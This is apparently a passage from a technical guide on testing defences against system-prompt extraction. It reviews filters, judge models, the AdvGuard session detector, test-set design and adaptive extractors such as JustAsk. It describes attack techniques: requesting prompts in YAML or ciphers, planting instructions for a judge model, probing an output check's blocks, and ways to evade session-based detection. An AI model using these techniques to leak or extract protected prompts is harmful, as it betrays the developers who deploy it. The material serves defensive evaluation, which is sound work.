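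Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to write out the prompt in an altered form that could be converted back. Averaged over three collections of prompts, this almost never worked on the small Alpaca model, but it worked 35% of the time on a larger Vicuna model and 72% of the time on the largest Llama 2 model. Alpaca was safe mainly because it couldn't carry out the alteration. None of the three could reliably apply a simple cipher, so most successes came from an easier change. They predicted that filters would become less effective as models became more capable. That seems right, since current models translate and re-encode text far more reliably than Llama 2 did.

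The filter misses a leak of the bank's refund rule if the wording has been altered in certain ways. "Refund a late fee only if the customer asks twice" has ten words, which gives the filter six runs of five consecutive words to match. None of those runs appear in a French translation, in a version that replaces the letters with a code, or in one that breaks up the word order according to a fixed scheme. Anyone who knows how the text was altered can still recover the whole rule.

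A filter can reverse some alterations before it compares the texts. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained 16-character secrets into models and then searched the replies for them. Their search removed everything except letters and digits, which dealt with added spaces and punctuation, and it decoded one common encoding. But they point out that a leak that no efficient decoder can recognise is outside the scope of any such check. Developers can add a step for each alteration they think of, but an attacker may find one they didn't think of.

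Partial copies also get through. Nayan and colleagues tested a filter that deletes prompt text from replies, using the attacks PLeak and LeakAgent. On the model Qwen 2.5, exact recovery fell from 95% to 11% under PLeak and 19% under LeakAgent. Much of the wording still got out, with a ROUGE-L (word-overlap) score of 0.66 under both attacks.

The developer also has to choose what to compare the reply with. Quarkslab's change of format probably left many phrases intact, because a model usually keeps a document's wording when it prints the document as data. An overlap filter might have caught those phrases if it had checked replies against the internal procedures as well as the system prompt. But a support assistant is supposed to quote some of its documents to customers, so the developer would first have to mark which ones are internal.

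### Planted strings and similarity scores

Some output checks look for a planted secret instead of shared wording. Vigil and Rebuff put a random string at the start of the system prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in a reply. In Gakh and Bahsi's tests, Vigil's version flagged none of the 11,000 attempts and Rebuff's flagged no more than 1% in any class, even though the researchers had chosen only attempts that made the application leak.

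They then added a line to the system prompt that told the model about the string and asked it to include the string whenever someone requested its instructions. With this change, Rebuff's check caught between 41% and 94% of each class, or 72% on average. Direct requests were the hardest to catch. The improvement depends on the model following the added line. This is a weak basis for a security check because many extraction attempts work by getting the model to ignore its instructions.

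A check can also compare the embeddings of the reply and the system prompt, which should catch paraphrases that an overlap filter misses. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* uses this method and sets the threshold to miss as few leaks as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. There could be many of them. In the earlier stock-control example, a threshold that blocked the good reconstruction with any margin would also block the harmless refusal.

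Another Vigil check compares the reply with the user's message, on the theory that the two differ more in meaning when an attack has succeeded. The scores for ordinary messages were spread across the whole range, and Gakh and Bahsi could find no useful threshold.

### Judge models on the output

A judge model can score finished tests, and it can also serve as a live check that catches translated or reworded rules. As a live check, it has to evaluate every reply before the user receives it, and a false alarm leaves the user without an answer.

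Recent results are good, though they come from related problems. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) studies what happens to confidential information when one AI agent hands work to another. Its judge sorts each output into exact disclosure, paraphrase, disclosure of the general category, or no disclosure. On a human-audited sample, the judge's recall was 95% to 98%, depending on the model involved, and more than 97% of its flags were correct.

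In *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of privacy leaks between agents, a judge used alone had 92.6% recall and a 6.2% false positive rate on 1,000 segments of agent activity. At that rate, a live check would hold back 620 of every 10,000 harmless replies. The benchmark's best overall results came from combining the judge with planted strings and text patterns.

A judge's verdict also depends on how much of the exchange it reads. Feng and Stiller note that a judge that sees only the output can identify protected content but can't tell where it came from. For example, a customer might find the bank's refund rule on a forum, paste it into the chat and ask the assistant to correct the spelling. The judge would report a leak because the corrected text contains the rule, even though the assistant has told the customer nothing new.

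A judge that also reads the request can avoid this mistake, and it can recognise a bare "yes" to a correct guess as a leak. Sahu and colleagues gave their judge the system prompt, the request and the reply, and told it to count fragments, paraphrases and encoded text as leaks. However, this exposes the judge to text written by the attacker.

An extraction attempt can defeat a language model used as a check, as Gakh and Bahsi found with Rebuff. Rebuff asks a language model, the judge, to score each incoming message for signs of attack. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, some extraction attempts made it print its own instructions instead of a score. Gakh and Bahsi then wrote messages that led the judge to score a harmless passage instead of the attempt, but still made the main application leak its system prompt. These messages also worked with GPT-4o as the judge, because the flaw was in how Rebuff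 inserted the user's text into the judge's instructions. Gakh and Bahsi recommend removing characters that could be mistaken for the end of the user's text.

Both models are now old, and a current model with better-separated instructions would be harder to fool. Rebuff's judge checked inputs, but an output judge is exposed to a similar attack, since an attacker who can influence the reply can try to put instructions for the judge in it.

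A judge that reads one exchange at a time can also miss a leak that builds up over many exchanges. A customer might ask 20 narrow questions about refunds and get short answers, none of which gives away a whole rule. Together, the answers could reveal the bank's entire refund policy.

### How AdvGuard checks a session

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues presented in October 2026, is a session check designed for attempts spread over many messages. It reads the user's messages in order but has no access to the replies or the system prompt. It works in four steps:

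1. A classifier trained on extraction attempts gives each new message a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.8, AdvGuard blocks the message immediately.
2. Messages that pass go into a similarity graph, a map of which messages resemble each other. AdvGuard finds the earlier message that is closest in meaning to the new one, using embeddings, and links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand using 10,000 ordinary messages, so that unrelated questions usually stay unlinked.
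3. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each group of linked messages. Once a group has 30 messages, an outlier test called Grubbs' test checks whether the largest total is too far above the others to be normal variation.
4. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links in that group and classifies it as extraction or ordinary use. When the verdict is extraction, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in the session.

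The total in the third step grows with both the number of messages and their similarity. Each message links to at most one earlier message, so a group of 30 has 29 links. If the average similarity is 0.7, the total is 29 × 0.7, or about 20. Two loosely related questions from an ordinary customer might have a total of 0.6.

The outlier test compares the largest total with the average:

G = (largest total − mean of the totals) / standard deviation of the totals

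A fixed limit is simpler than the outlier test but worked badly. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a limit of 0.5 on the total wrongly flagged about half of the ordinary messages, while the outlier test flagged 6.7%.

The fourth step is needed because innocent users can also produce large groups. Someone who asks for 30 revisions of a complaint letter, for example, will send many similar messages. A chain, in which each message resembles the one before, can have the same total as a star, in which many messages resemble a single earlier one. The neural network can distinguish them because its input includes which links share a message. On WildChat, adding the network reduced the false positive rate from 6.7% to 3.2% without lowering recall.

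### How well AdvGuard performed

Nayan and colleagues mixed attempts from the four attack methods into ordinary traffic, one for every nine ordinary messages. AdvGuard's recall was between 91% and 100%, and its false positive rate was at most 3.4%. It caught at least 94% of the LeakAgent attempts, compared with about 35% that PromptGuard had caught and about 72% that LLM Guard had caught. The comparison favours AdvGuard somewhat, because its first classifier had been trained on extraction attempts, while the other two tools ran as released.

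The researchers also let PLeak and LeakAgent attack a protected model directly and adjust their attempts based on its replies and refusals. The table shows the range across both attacks and four models. Exact and substring match are shares of prompts recovered, and the other two rows are similarity scores.

| Measure of leakage | No defence | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.73–0.95 | 0.00–0.01 |
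| Substring match | 0.74–0.98 | 0.01–0.09 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.81–0.99 | 0.02–0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.91–0.98 | 0.12–0.52 |

LeakAgent still recovered a good deal from Qwen 2.5 with AdvGuard in place, although the first two rows suggest that AdvGuard nearly eliminated leakage. Only 1% of the prompts came out exactly, but the ROUGE-L score was 0.52, so roughly half the wording may have come out in the right order.

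PromptKeeper, a method from Jiang and colleagues, uses the reply and the system prompt to test whether the reply looks as if the model had the prompt. It had a lower substring score than AdvGuard in seven of the eight combinations of attack and model. AdvGuard came close using only the user's messages, which is useful for a developer who can't inspect the model's output.

To test the graph classifier on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers trained it on three of the four attack methods and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each method. Mean recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. The test items were whole graphs, built from messages that had already been grouped. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise an unfamiliar attack from a finished graph, but not that the earlier steps would produce that graph from live traffic.

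### Where AdvGuard may fail

The graph stage acts too late to stop a quick attack. Only messages that pass the first classifier enter the graph, and the outlier test doesn't run until a group has 30 of them. By then, at least 29 related messages have reached the model. Zhang and colleagues needed only five requests to recover most of the prompts in their development set. An attacker like that would finish before the outlier test ran, so AdvGuard's protection would come entirely from the first classifier.

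That classifier caught between 95% and nearly 100% of the attempts in five collections when the researchers switched off the graph analysis, but 69% in a separate test with multi-turn conversations. At the lower rate, about nine of 29 attempts would reach the model (0.31 × 29 ≈ 9), and a single leak might be enough. The low leakage in the table above is probably due largely to the first classifier, since the attacks would otherwise have had plenty of time to succeed.

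The researchers set the graph's minimum at 30 messages because recall became unstable with a minimum of ten. They acknowledge that very short sessions and sparse attacks may escape early detection.

AdvGuard also needs to link messages from the same person. It relies on related messages staying in one session, and the researchers exclude attackers who cooperate across accounts or separate sessions. Zhang and colleagues reset the conversation after every request, so if an application starts a new session with each conversation, AdvGuard would never have two of their messages to group. Tying the session to an account would help. Nayan and colleagues correctly argue that spreading an attack over several identities raises its cost, but on a free service the extra accounts may cost very little.

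The models that AdvGuard protected were small: GPT-2, from 2019, and versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. This matters more for the leakage figures than for detection, because AdvGuard never reads the model's replies. A stronger model might refuse more of the attempts that get past AdvGuard, or it might answer them more completely.

The similarity graph depends on a small embedding model to match messages with similar meanings. All the prompts in the evaluation were in English, so the results don't show whether this matching works in other languages or in conversations that switch between languages. The researchers expect the graph to be less sensitive to heavily disguised messages and to attackers who vary their style. PLeak and LeakAgent adapted to the model's replies, but both are older than AdvGuard, so neither was designed with its similarity graph in mind.

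## Building a test set and running it

A test set is a fixed collection of extraction attempts that a tester sends to an application. The choice of attempts can affect the result as much as the guardrail does. LLM Guard's recall, for example, varied between different teams' attempts. Testers therefore sort attempts into families, groups that use the same trick in different words, and report a result for each family.

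The number of families matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose a tester sends the bank's assistant 950 direct requests for its instructions and 50 requests for them in an unusual output format. The guardrail stops every direct request but only ten of the others, so 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, an attack success rate of 4%. By family, the rates are 0% and 80%. If the tester adds another 1,000 direct requests, the overall rate falls to 2%, although the guardrail is no better. Quarkslab's testers likewise had no success until they switched to a new family.

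A large test set can also overstate how well a classifier works if the classifier was trained on similar messages. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 messages from 18 datasets, including some extraction attempts, and trained classifiers to separate attacks from ordinary messages. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random ordinary message. When the training and test messages came from the same datasets, one classifier had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the classifier put about 9% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%. Another classifier correctly identified a message's dataset 96.6% of the time, which suggests that the first had partly learned to recognise sources. A dataset isn't quite the same as a family, but the result is a good reason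 to take attempts from several sources.

### The main families

In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted extraction attempts into 14 categories. Most of an existing collection of 569 attempts fell into a few categories, so they selected and wrote their own set of 42, three for each category. The table groups the categories by what they do.

| What the attempt does | Raccoon's categories |
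|---|---|
| Changes the apparent situation | A fictional scenario without restrictions; an order to disregard earlier instructions; a pretence that a new context has begun; an invented exception |
| Steers the form of the reply | A dictated opening; a ban on refusing; a blank to fill in; examples of the desired answer |
| Disguises the request or the reply | A code or cipher; another language; a request split into parts; a request hidden in a data structure |
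| Crowds out the prohibition | Irrelevant extra instructions; repetition of the request |

Raccoon summarises its results in three ways that can give very different impressions. Without any defence, the best single attempt against the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 succeeded 84% of the time. The best attempt in each category succeeded 32% of the time on average. Only 7% of the categories contained an attempt that worked more than half the time. The first figure shows how bad the worst weakness is, and the last gives a better idea of how many weaknesses there are.

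Wang and colleagues also combined categories in pairs. When the system prompt included an instruction to keep it confidential, the best ordinary attempt on the same model succeeded 26% of the time, and the best combination succeeded 53% of the time. A test set should therefore include some combinations, even if the guardrail handles each trick well by itself.

Raccoon discarded attempts that failed in early trials, so its success rates describe promising attempts rather than typical ones. Its list of attacks also has no category for structured output formats or for narrow questions that each reveal a little of the system prompt.

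### Testing tools

Garak and Promptfoo automate much of the work. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) compare their tool to a network scanner. Garak's probes send prompts to a model or application, and its detectors check the replies for signs of failure. Components called buffs vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them. Garak logs every prompt, reply and score, and lists the successful attempts separately.

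The extraction probe in garak tries direct requests, encoding tricks and role-play on system prompts from two public collections, with a default sample of 50 prompts. The probe's detector scores each reply by the share of the system prompt's four-character sequences that appear in it. Because the probe supplies its own system prompts, a default run measures how readily a model reveals those prompts, which may be weak evidence of how readily it would reveal the developer's own.

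Promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, starts from the developer's prompt and generates attempts to suit it. Promptfoo's *Prompt Extraction Plugin* lists five kinds:

- direct requests
- social engineering, such as posing as a new colleague
- requests for part of the configuration
- scenarios that seem to justify disclosure
- attempts to exploit confusion about the assistant's role

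Under its grading, a reply can lose marks for breaking character as well as for leaking the prompt, so developers should check the failures against their own definition of a leak.

The same caution applies to ready-made test sets. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) used Promptfoo to generate some of the attempts in a test set for leak detection. About 44% of these came from the extraction generator and 41% from the hijacking generator, which tries to divert an assistant from its purpose. The rest came from a generator for overriding the system prompt. An overall score on this set would depend heavily on attempts that mainly aimed to do something other than read the prompt.

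Testers can send a test set through the whole application or directly to the filter, as Promptfoo's *Testing and Validating Guardrails* explains. Testing the filter alone is quicker and measures its recall, but measuring the attack success rate requires testing the whole application.

### Preparing a run

Before a run, the tester freezes the model, the system prompt and the rules. If any of them changes partway through, the tester can't tell which version produced a given result. The tester should record the model's release as well as its name, because results can differ between releases. Wang and colleagues tried three releases of GPT-3.5 with a confidentiality instruction in the prompt, and the best attempt succeeded 61% of the time on the oldest, 26% on the next and 57% on the newest. Derczynski and colleagues point out that providers sometimes update live models from one day to the next,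 so the tester should ask for a dated version if there is one.

The tester also plants a secret in the system prompt and decides what will count as a leak. The tester then runs each attempt in a new conversation so that earlier refusals don't influence the reply. If an attempt consists of several messages, they all go in the same conversation.

### Sending each attempt several times

Most applications choose the model's words partly at random, so the same attempt can fail once and succeed the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts from a judge model across runs. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12%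 did, though the judge caused some of those changes.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the verdict from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling results across temperatures.

Those numbers are probably too low for extraction tests. They are enough to find out what a model usually does, but an attacker can resend a message until it works. If an attempt leaks one time in ten, a tester who sends it once has a 90% chance of seeing no leak. With ten tries, the chance is still 35% (0.9^10). The tester should also turn off any caching, because otherwise the application may return the same stored reply every time.

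A tester who sends each attempt several times can calculate the success rate per message or per attempt. Suppose the tester sends 100 attempts ten times each, and five of them extract the system prompt twice each. The success rate is 1% per message (10 out of 1,000) but 5% per attempt (5 out of 100). The per-attempt rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve, so a report that gives only the per-message rate could mislead readers.

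### Recording what each check did

The log should contain the result of every check, the model's draft reply, and the reply the user received. Without the draft, the tester can't tell whether an output check stopped a leak or blocked a harmless refusal.

A reply that isn't flagged may never have been checked. One of Promptfoo's tests, documented in *Guardrails*, treats a reply with no guardrail information as unflagged. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* explains that when Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and replies, is unavailable, Google's Vertex AI platform can skip it and continue. The tester would then see an ordinary reply and might conclude that the filter had approved it.

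Some guardrails only record a warning and still deliver the reply, so a flag doesn't prove that the guardrail blocked anything. Promptfoo has an optional setting that passes a whole test whenever the guardrail raises a flag. If the guardrail only warns, this setting would record a leak as a successful defence.

Some platforms also report a block as an error, and Promptfoo then skips its tests on that reply. Promptfoo's documentation recommends treating timeouts and filter errors as indeterminate. A tester can rerun those attempts but should not count them as blocked or safe.

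### The four outcomes

Once the tester has set errors aside, each attempt has one of four outcomes:

- **Blocked at input:** an input or session check stops the message before it reaches the model.
- **Refused by the model:** the model replies without disclosing protected content. This includes replies that ignore the request or invent a prompt.
- **Blocked at output:** the model discloses protected content in its draft, but an output check holds it back.
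- **Leaked:** protected content reaches the user.

Only leaks count towards the attack success rate. When the model refuses, the attack has failed, but that doesn't show that the filter works. If the developer later switches to a model that refuses less often, the filter will have to stop attempts that the old model refused.

Switching checks off one at a time shows how much each one contributes. The invented run from the first section had 200 attempts, of which the input check blocked 170 and two leaked. Suppose the tester repeats it with different checks switched off, and the model always gives the same reply to the same attempt:

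| Checks running | Blocked at input | Refused by the model | Blocked at output | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 170 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Output check only | 0 | 180 | 15 | 5 |
| Input check only | 170 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 180 | 0 | 20 |

The input check blocked 170 attempts but prevented only three leaks, reducing the total from five to two. The model would have refused 156 of the 170 anyway, and the output check would have caught 11 of the other 14. The input check matters more if the output check fails, because it then reduces the number of leaks from 20 to six. The run with neither check is worth including because it shows how much of the protection comes from the model.

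### Refusals in published tests

Real filters can also look more effective than they are when the model would have refused anyway. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) sent 720 harmful requests to a small Qwen model, with and without an input filter called Jev. Jev blocked 698 of the requests, or 97%. Without the filter, the model left 193 unanswered, including 188 that Jev blocked. The filter therefore stopped 510 requests that the model would have answered, or 71% of the total. These requests were not extraction attempts, but the same calculation applies to extraction tests.

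They also tested a version with an output check for borderline requests. The check reduced the number of harmful requests the system answered from 47 to 40, but it also blocked six replies to harmless questions, so its net benefit was fairly small.

An output check can also look worse than it is. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three unnamed platforms before March 2025. The platforms' output filters blocked two, one and none of 123 jailbreak attempts. Unit 42 explains that the model often refused by itself, which left the filter nothing to block. A fairer measure is the share blocked among replies that disclosed something. In the invented run with only the output check, that is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

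Testers don't always need a separate run for each combination of checks. Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved the model's reply to every prompt and had Jev score all the prompts and all 774 replies that weren't refusals. They could then calculate what each combination would have done. This works for fixed, single-message attempts, but not if the tester writes the next message in response to a refusal, because switching off a check would change the rest of the conversation.

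### The Keysight encoding study

Sahu and colleagues at the test-equipment company Keysight tested in detail one family of attacks, which ask for the system prompt in another format or code. They wrote 80 system prompts for assistants in areas such as finance and healthcare, each containing something sensitive, such as an API identifier. They kept the 46 prompts that all their models protected when asked for them directly, and report results for seven models.

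They first used harmless requests to check which formats each model could produce. This was sensible because a model that can't write Morse code would otherwise seem secure against requests for its system prompt in Morse code. They then asked for each system prompt in each remaining format, and a judge model decided whether the reply disclosed any of the prompt.

For a model *M* and an encoding *e*, they define the attack success rate as

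ASR(M, e) = (1 / |S|) × Σ Leak(M, s, e)

where *S* is the set of system prompts, |S| is the number of prompts in it, and the sum runs over every prompt *s* in *S*. Leak is 1 if the model discloses any of that prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is therefore the share of system prompts that leak in a given format.

The researchers then had a reasoning model rewrite the system prompts with stricter confidentiality rules and repeated the test. The table gives selected results for two models, with each change shown as a percentage of the original rate.

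| Requested format | GPT-4.1-mini, before | After | Change | LLaMA-3-8B, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML (configuration file) | 96% | 63% | −34% | 89% | 54% | −39% |
| TOML (configuration file) | 91% | 41% | −55% | 87% | 61% | −30% |
| Gitignore (list of files to skip) | 91% | 28% | −69% | 83% | 63% | −24% |
| JSON (structured data) | 24% | 4% | −82% | 67% | 57% | −16% |
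| Leetspeak (digits for letters) | 35% | 7% | −81% | 61% | 65% | +7% |
| Base64 (letter-and-digit code) | 9% | 0% | −100% | 9% | 4% | −50% |

Configuration formats worked far better than codes. Sahu and colleagues think models treat a request for YAML as a harmless formatting task, which fits what happened at Quarkslab. But GPT-4.1-mini leaked 96% of the prompts as YAML and only 24% as JSON, although both are common structured data formats. A tester who tried only JSON would have badly underestimated the danger from structured formats, so each family of attacks needs several variants.

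The study tested models without any filters, so each attempt could end only in a refusal or a leak. A guardrail such as an overlap filter might have done well against the most successful formats, since it could probably have caught many of the YAML replies.

### What the refusal baseline selects

The test set keeps only system prompts that the model doesn't reveal when asked directly, which is meant to isolate the effect of the requested format. If the model refuses the plain request but writes out its prompt when asked for YAML, the format seems to be the reason it complied.

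This reasoning works only if the two requests are otherwise the same, and the paper is unclear about that. It describes the direct requests in one place as asking for the system instructions and in another as asking for protected details, such as a confidential variable. The encoded requests were for the whole prompt. A model might withhold a key but reveal the rest of its instructions in plain English, in which case the leak would have little to do with YAML. A plain-text request for the whole prompt would have been a better baseline. The baseline also needs several tries per prompt, for the same reason the attempts do.

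The baseline also limits which prompts the results cover. The researchers dropped 34 of the 80 prompts because at least one model didn't reliably protect them. Those were presumably the weaker prompts, so the leak rates for all 80 would probably have been higher. The published rates probably don't apply to a prompt that already leaks on a direct request.

### How much the rewording helped

The rewritten prompts forbid partial and complete disclosure, tell the model when to refuse, and put confidentiality above any instruction from the user. In the example Sahu and colleagues give, a two-sentence prompt grows to about eight sentences, although they emphasise how small the changes were. Longer confidentiality instructions also protected better in Raccoon, so some of the benefit may come from length.

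Across the 13 formats in the paper's main table, the rewording reduced leaks by 89% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 67% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and roughly 62% to 66% on GPT-4.1-mini. On LLaMA-3-8B, the reduction was only 19%, and the model leaked one or two more prompts than before with three of the codes that alter letters.

The figure for GPT-4.1-mini is a range because of an apparent misprint. Its rate for the system-log format after the rewording is given as 21.17%, which no whole number of prompts out of 46 can produce. The intended figure may be 21.74% (ten prompts) or 2.17% (one prompt). The original rate was 15.2%, so the rewording could have raised or lowered it.

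The paper's percentage reductions also contain errors. For symbolic codes such as Morse, the correct reduction for the Mistral and Phi models is 100%, because their rates fell to zero. Granite leaked nothing in those codes before or after, so its reduction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The rates for these three models imply totals of 29, 30 and 34 prompts, not 46.

The results by category are also hard to compare across models. The paper calls them averages, but GPT-4.1-mini's figure for structured formats is 97.8%, higher than its rate for any single format listed. That is 45 of 46 prompts, so it is probably the share that leaked in at least one structured format. The figures for Mistral, Phi and Granite are ordinary averages, which makes those models look safer by comparison.

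The judge also changed between the original and reworded prompts, which complicates the comparison. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies to the original prompts, including its own, while GPT-OSS-120B judged the replies to the rewritten ones. Sahu and colleagues say that using two judges reduces bias, but both would have had to judge both sets of replies for that to work. The fall on Gemini is probably too large for the change of judge to explain, but the change might explain the 19% on LLaMA-3-8B.

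None of the seven models is among the newest, and the researchers chose models that don't reason at length before answering. A current model could do much better or worse on the same requests, so developers need to rerun the test on the model they use.

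## Testers that change their requests after each reply

The Keysight researchers chose their requests in advance, so the models' replies could not affect later ones. An adaptive tester is a person or program that chooses each request after seeing how the application answered the last one, as a real attacker does.

### What makes a tester adaptive

A test is adaptive if the tester uses the assistant's replies to decide what to send next. A test that sends 10,000 prepared attempts regardless of the replies is fixed, and so is a scripted five-message conversation if the script never changes. Quarkslab's testers were adaptive because, after their early attempts failed, they stopped asking the assistant about itself and asked for a different output format instead.

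Randomly swapping words in an old attempt isn't adaptive either, because the program learns nothing from the results. It becomes partly adaptive if it keeps the variants that work best and varies those further, as PromptFuzz does. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relied more heavily on feedback. It trained an attack-writing model by rewarding it when the target's reply resembled the hidden prompt. The replies it drew from one Mistral model scored 0.81 on the paper's measure of similarity to the true prompt, compared with 0.66 for PromptFuzz and 0.45 for handwritten attempts. Against the largest Llama model tested, PromptFuzz did slightly better, at 0.80 to 0.78.

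LeakAgent adapted only during training. For the final test, Nie and colleagues sent its five best attempts unchanged to applications with new system prompts. A developer who reuses those five attempts is running a fixed test, even though an adaptive program wrote them. ExtraHerO, the extraction method from Li and colleagues, adapts during the attack. It rewrites each request based on the last reply, and stops or starts again when the replies add nothing new.

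A tester can also adapt the attack to the defence's design. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using large computing budgets to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some attacks used a detector's confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see. The attacks on AdvGuard weren't tailored to its design.

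### What a refusal gives away

An adaptive tester also uses the way an attempt failed to choose the next one. An instant stock refusal probably came from an input check, while a refusal in the model's own words suggests that the message reached the model. If the application returns an empty reply after a long pause, an output check may have found something to block.

A block can even confirm a guess. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an e-mail assistant whose system prompt limited drafts to 100 words. An output check returned nothing whenever it detected a leak, so asking for the limit directly was unlikely to work. The researchers instead had the model repeat a series of guesses between 20 and 200. The check worked as designed, but it let most guesses through and blocked the ones close to 100, which revealed the approximate limit.

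When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it replaces the blocked reply with an ordinary one, which the model writes under a dummy prompt. The dummy prompt is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. In the e-mail example, the model then repeated every guess, right or wrong, so the tester learned nothing from the replies. However, after a false alarm, an ordinary customer gets an answer that ignores the application's real instructions. A simpler precaution is to return the same refusal from every check. The tester can then tell that a message was blocked, but not which check blocked it.

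### How JustAsk chooses a strategy

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026, revised in June) describes an adaptive tester called JustAsk, which the researchers ran in January 2026. It is a coding agent with 28 extraction strategies, 14 that use a single message and 14 that use a whole conversation. The researchers wrote the strategies by hand and kept them fixed during each test. The agent words each attempt itself and learns which strategy to try next on a particular model.

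To choose, it gives each strategy *s* a score called an upper confidence bound:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c × √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the strategy's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts across all strategies. The second term, weighted by a constant c that JustAsk sets to √2, is a bonus for strategies the agent has seldom tried, since a low success rate after one attempt may just be bad luck. The agent uses the strategy with the highest score.

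Suppose the agent has three strategies and has made 11 attempts. Strategy A succeeded in three of six, B in one of four, and C failed the only time the agent tried it. The next three steps might go as follows, with each score shown as success rate plus bonus:

| Attempts so far | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.50 + 0.89 = 1.39 | 0.25 + 1.09 = 1.34 | 0 + 2.19 = 2.19 | C, which fails |
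| 12 | 0.50 + 0.91 = 1.41 | 0.25 + 1.11 = 1.36 | 0 + 1.58 = 1.58 | C, which fails |
| 13 | 0.50 + 0.92 = 1.42 | 0.25 + 1.13 = 1.38 | 0 + 1.31 = 1.31 | A |

The agent tries C two more times because it has so little data on it. After three failures, C's bonus has shrunk enough for the agent to return to A, which has the best record. The bonuses for A and B grow slightly while the agent isn't trying them, so it would eventually try B again too.

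The published procedure can't work exactly as described. The formula divides by the number of times the agent has tried a strategy, so the usual practice is to try each strategy once before applying the formula. JustAsk has 28 strategies but only 20 attempts per model, so it would run out of attempts before trying them all. The procedure also stops at the first success, so every strategy tried earlier in the run has a success rate of zero. In Zheng and colleagues' logs, the agent continues after successes, so the actual runs must have differed from the published procedure.

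### Whether adapting helped

The best evidence that JustAsk's choices of strategy help comes from a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a system prompt the researchers knew. They compared JustAsk with an agent that picked strategies at random and one that had no strategies and just asked for the prompt. The table shows the highest embedding similarity between the true prompt and any text each agent extracted.

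| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Random strategies | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| JustAsk | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

JustAsk needed five attempts to reach the score that random choice reached with ten. With three attempts, the plain request did better than both, presumably because the agents had too little feedback to learn from.

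A fixed list can also beat an adaptive tester on easy targets. With three attempts per model, Raccoon's handwritten attempts scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3, compared with 0.752 for JustAsk. On GPT-4o, the hardest of the four models in that comparison, JustAsk was slightly ahead, at 0.727 to 0.701. It makes sense to run the fixed list first and use the slower adaptive test only on targets where the list fails. Zheng and colleagues also added Raccoon's attempts to JustAsk as extra strategies, which improved its results on some products.

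### Do consistent answers come from a real prompt?

Zheng and colleagues also ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models. They mostly couldn't see these models' system prompts, if any, so they measured success by how consistent the extracted answers were. Their consistency score averages two embedding similarities, one between answers obtained with the same strategy and one between answers obtained with different strategies. They counted a score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction.

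All 41 models met the success threshold. The 12 closed models, available only through a company's service, took 4.8 turns on average, the 23 models with openly available weights took 2.4, and the six community-modified models took 1.3. The 100% success rate depends heavily on the threshold. The lowest score was 0.715, and only 46% of the models would have met a threshold of 0.85.

Consistent answers are also weak evidence that a model had a system prompt to extract. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Developers who use it normally supply their own system prompt, so some of the 41 models may have had none. When asked for its instructions, a model without a system prompt can describe habits it learned in training, such as being honest and refusing harmful requests, and it will probably give much the same description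 every time.

Most of the extracted texts fit that explanation. Zheng and colleagues classified 68% of them as a basic identity with generic guidelines and 29% as detailed descriptions with specific rules. Only Grok produced the actual wording of a prompt.

The models' answers about who developed them are another reason for doubt. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) gave a wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one. A company is unlikely to write a system prompt that credits a competitor with its model, so these answers probably came from training data. The researchers give the same explanation. StepFun's Step3 gave StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the strategy. Its consistency score was still 0.77, so answers that contradicted each other on a basic fact passed the test.

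Embedding scores can be high even when nothing has leaked. Jiang and colleagues ran extraction attacks on two small models that had no system prompt, then compared the results with real prompts the models had never seen. The average similarity was about 0.73 for direct extraction attempts and 0.83 for prompts reconstructed from ordinary replies. Jiang and colleagues used a different embedding model from JustAsk's, so these figures don't show that 0.7 is too low a threshold. Still, the scores are high enough that a consistency test needs a control, such as running JustAsk on a model known to have no system prompt to measure how often it "extracts" one anyway.

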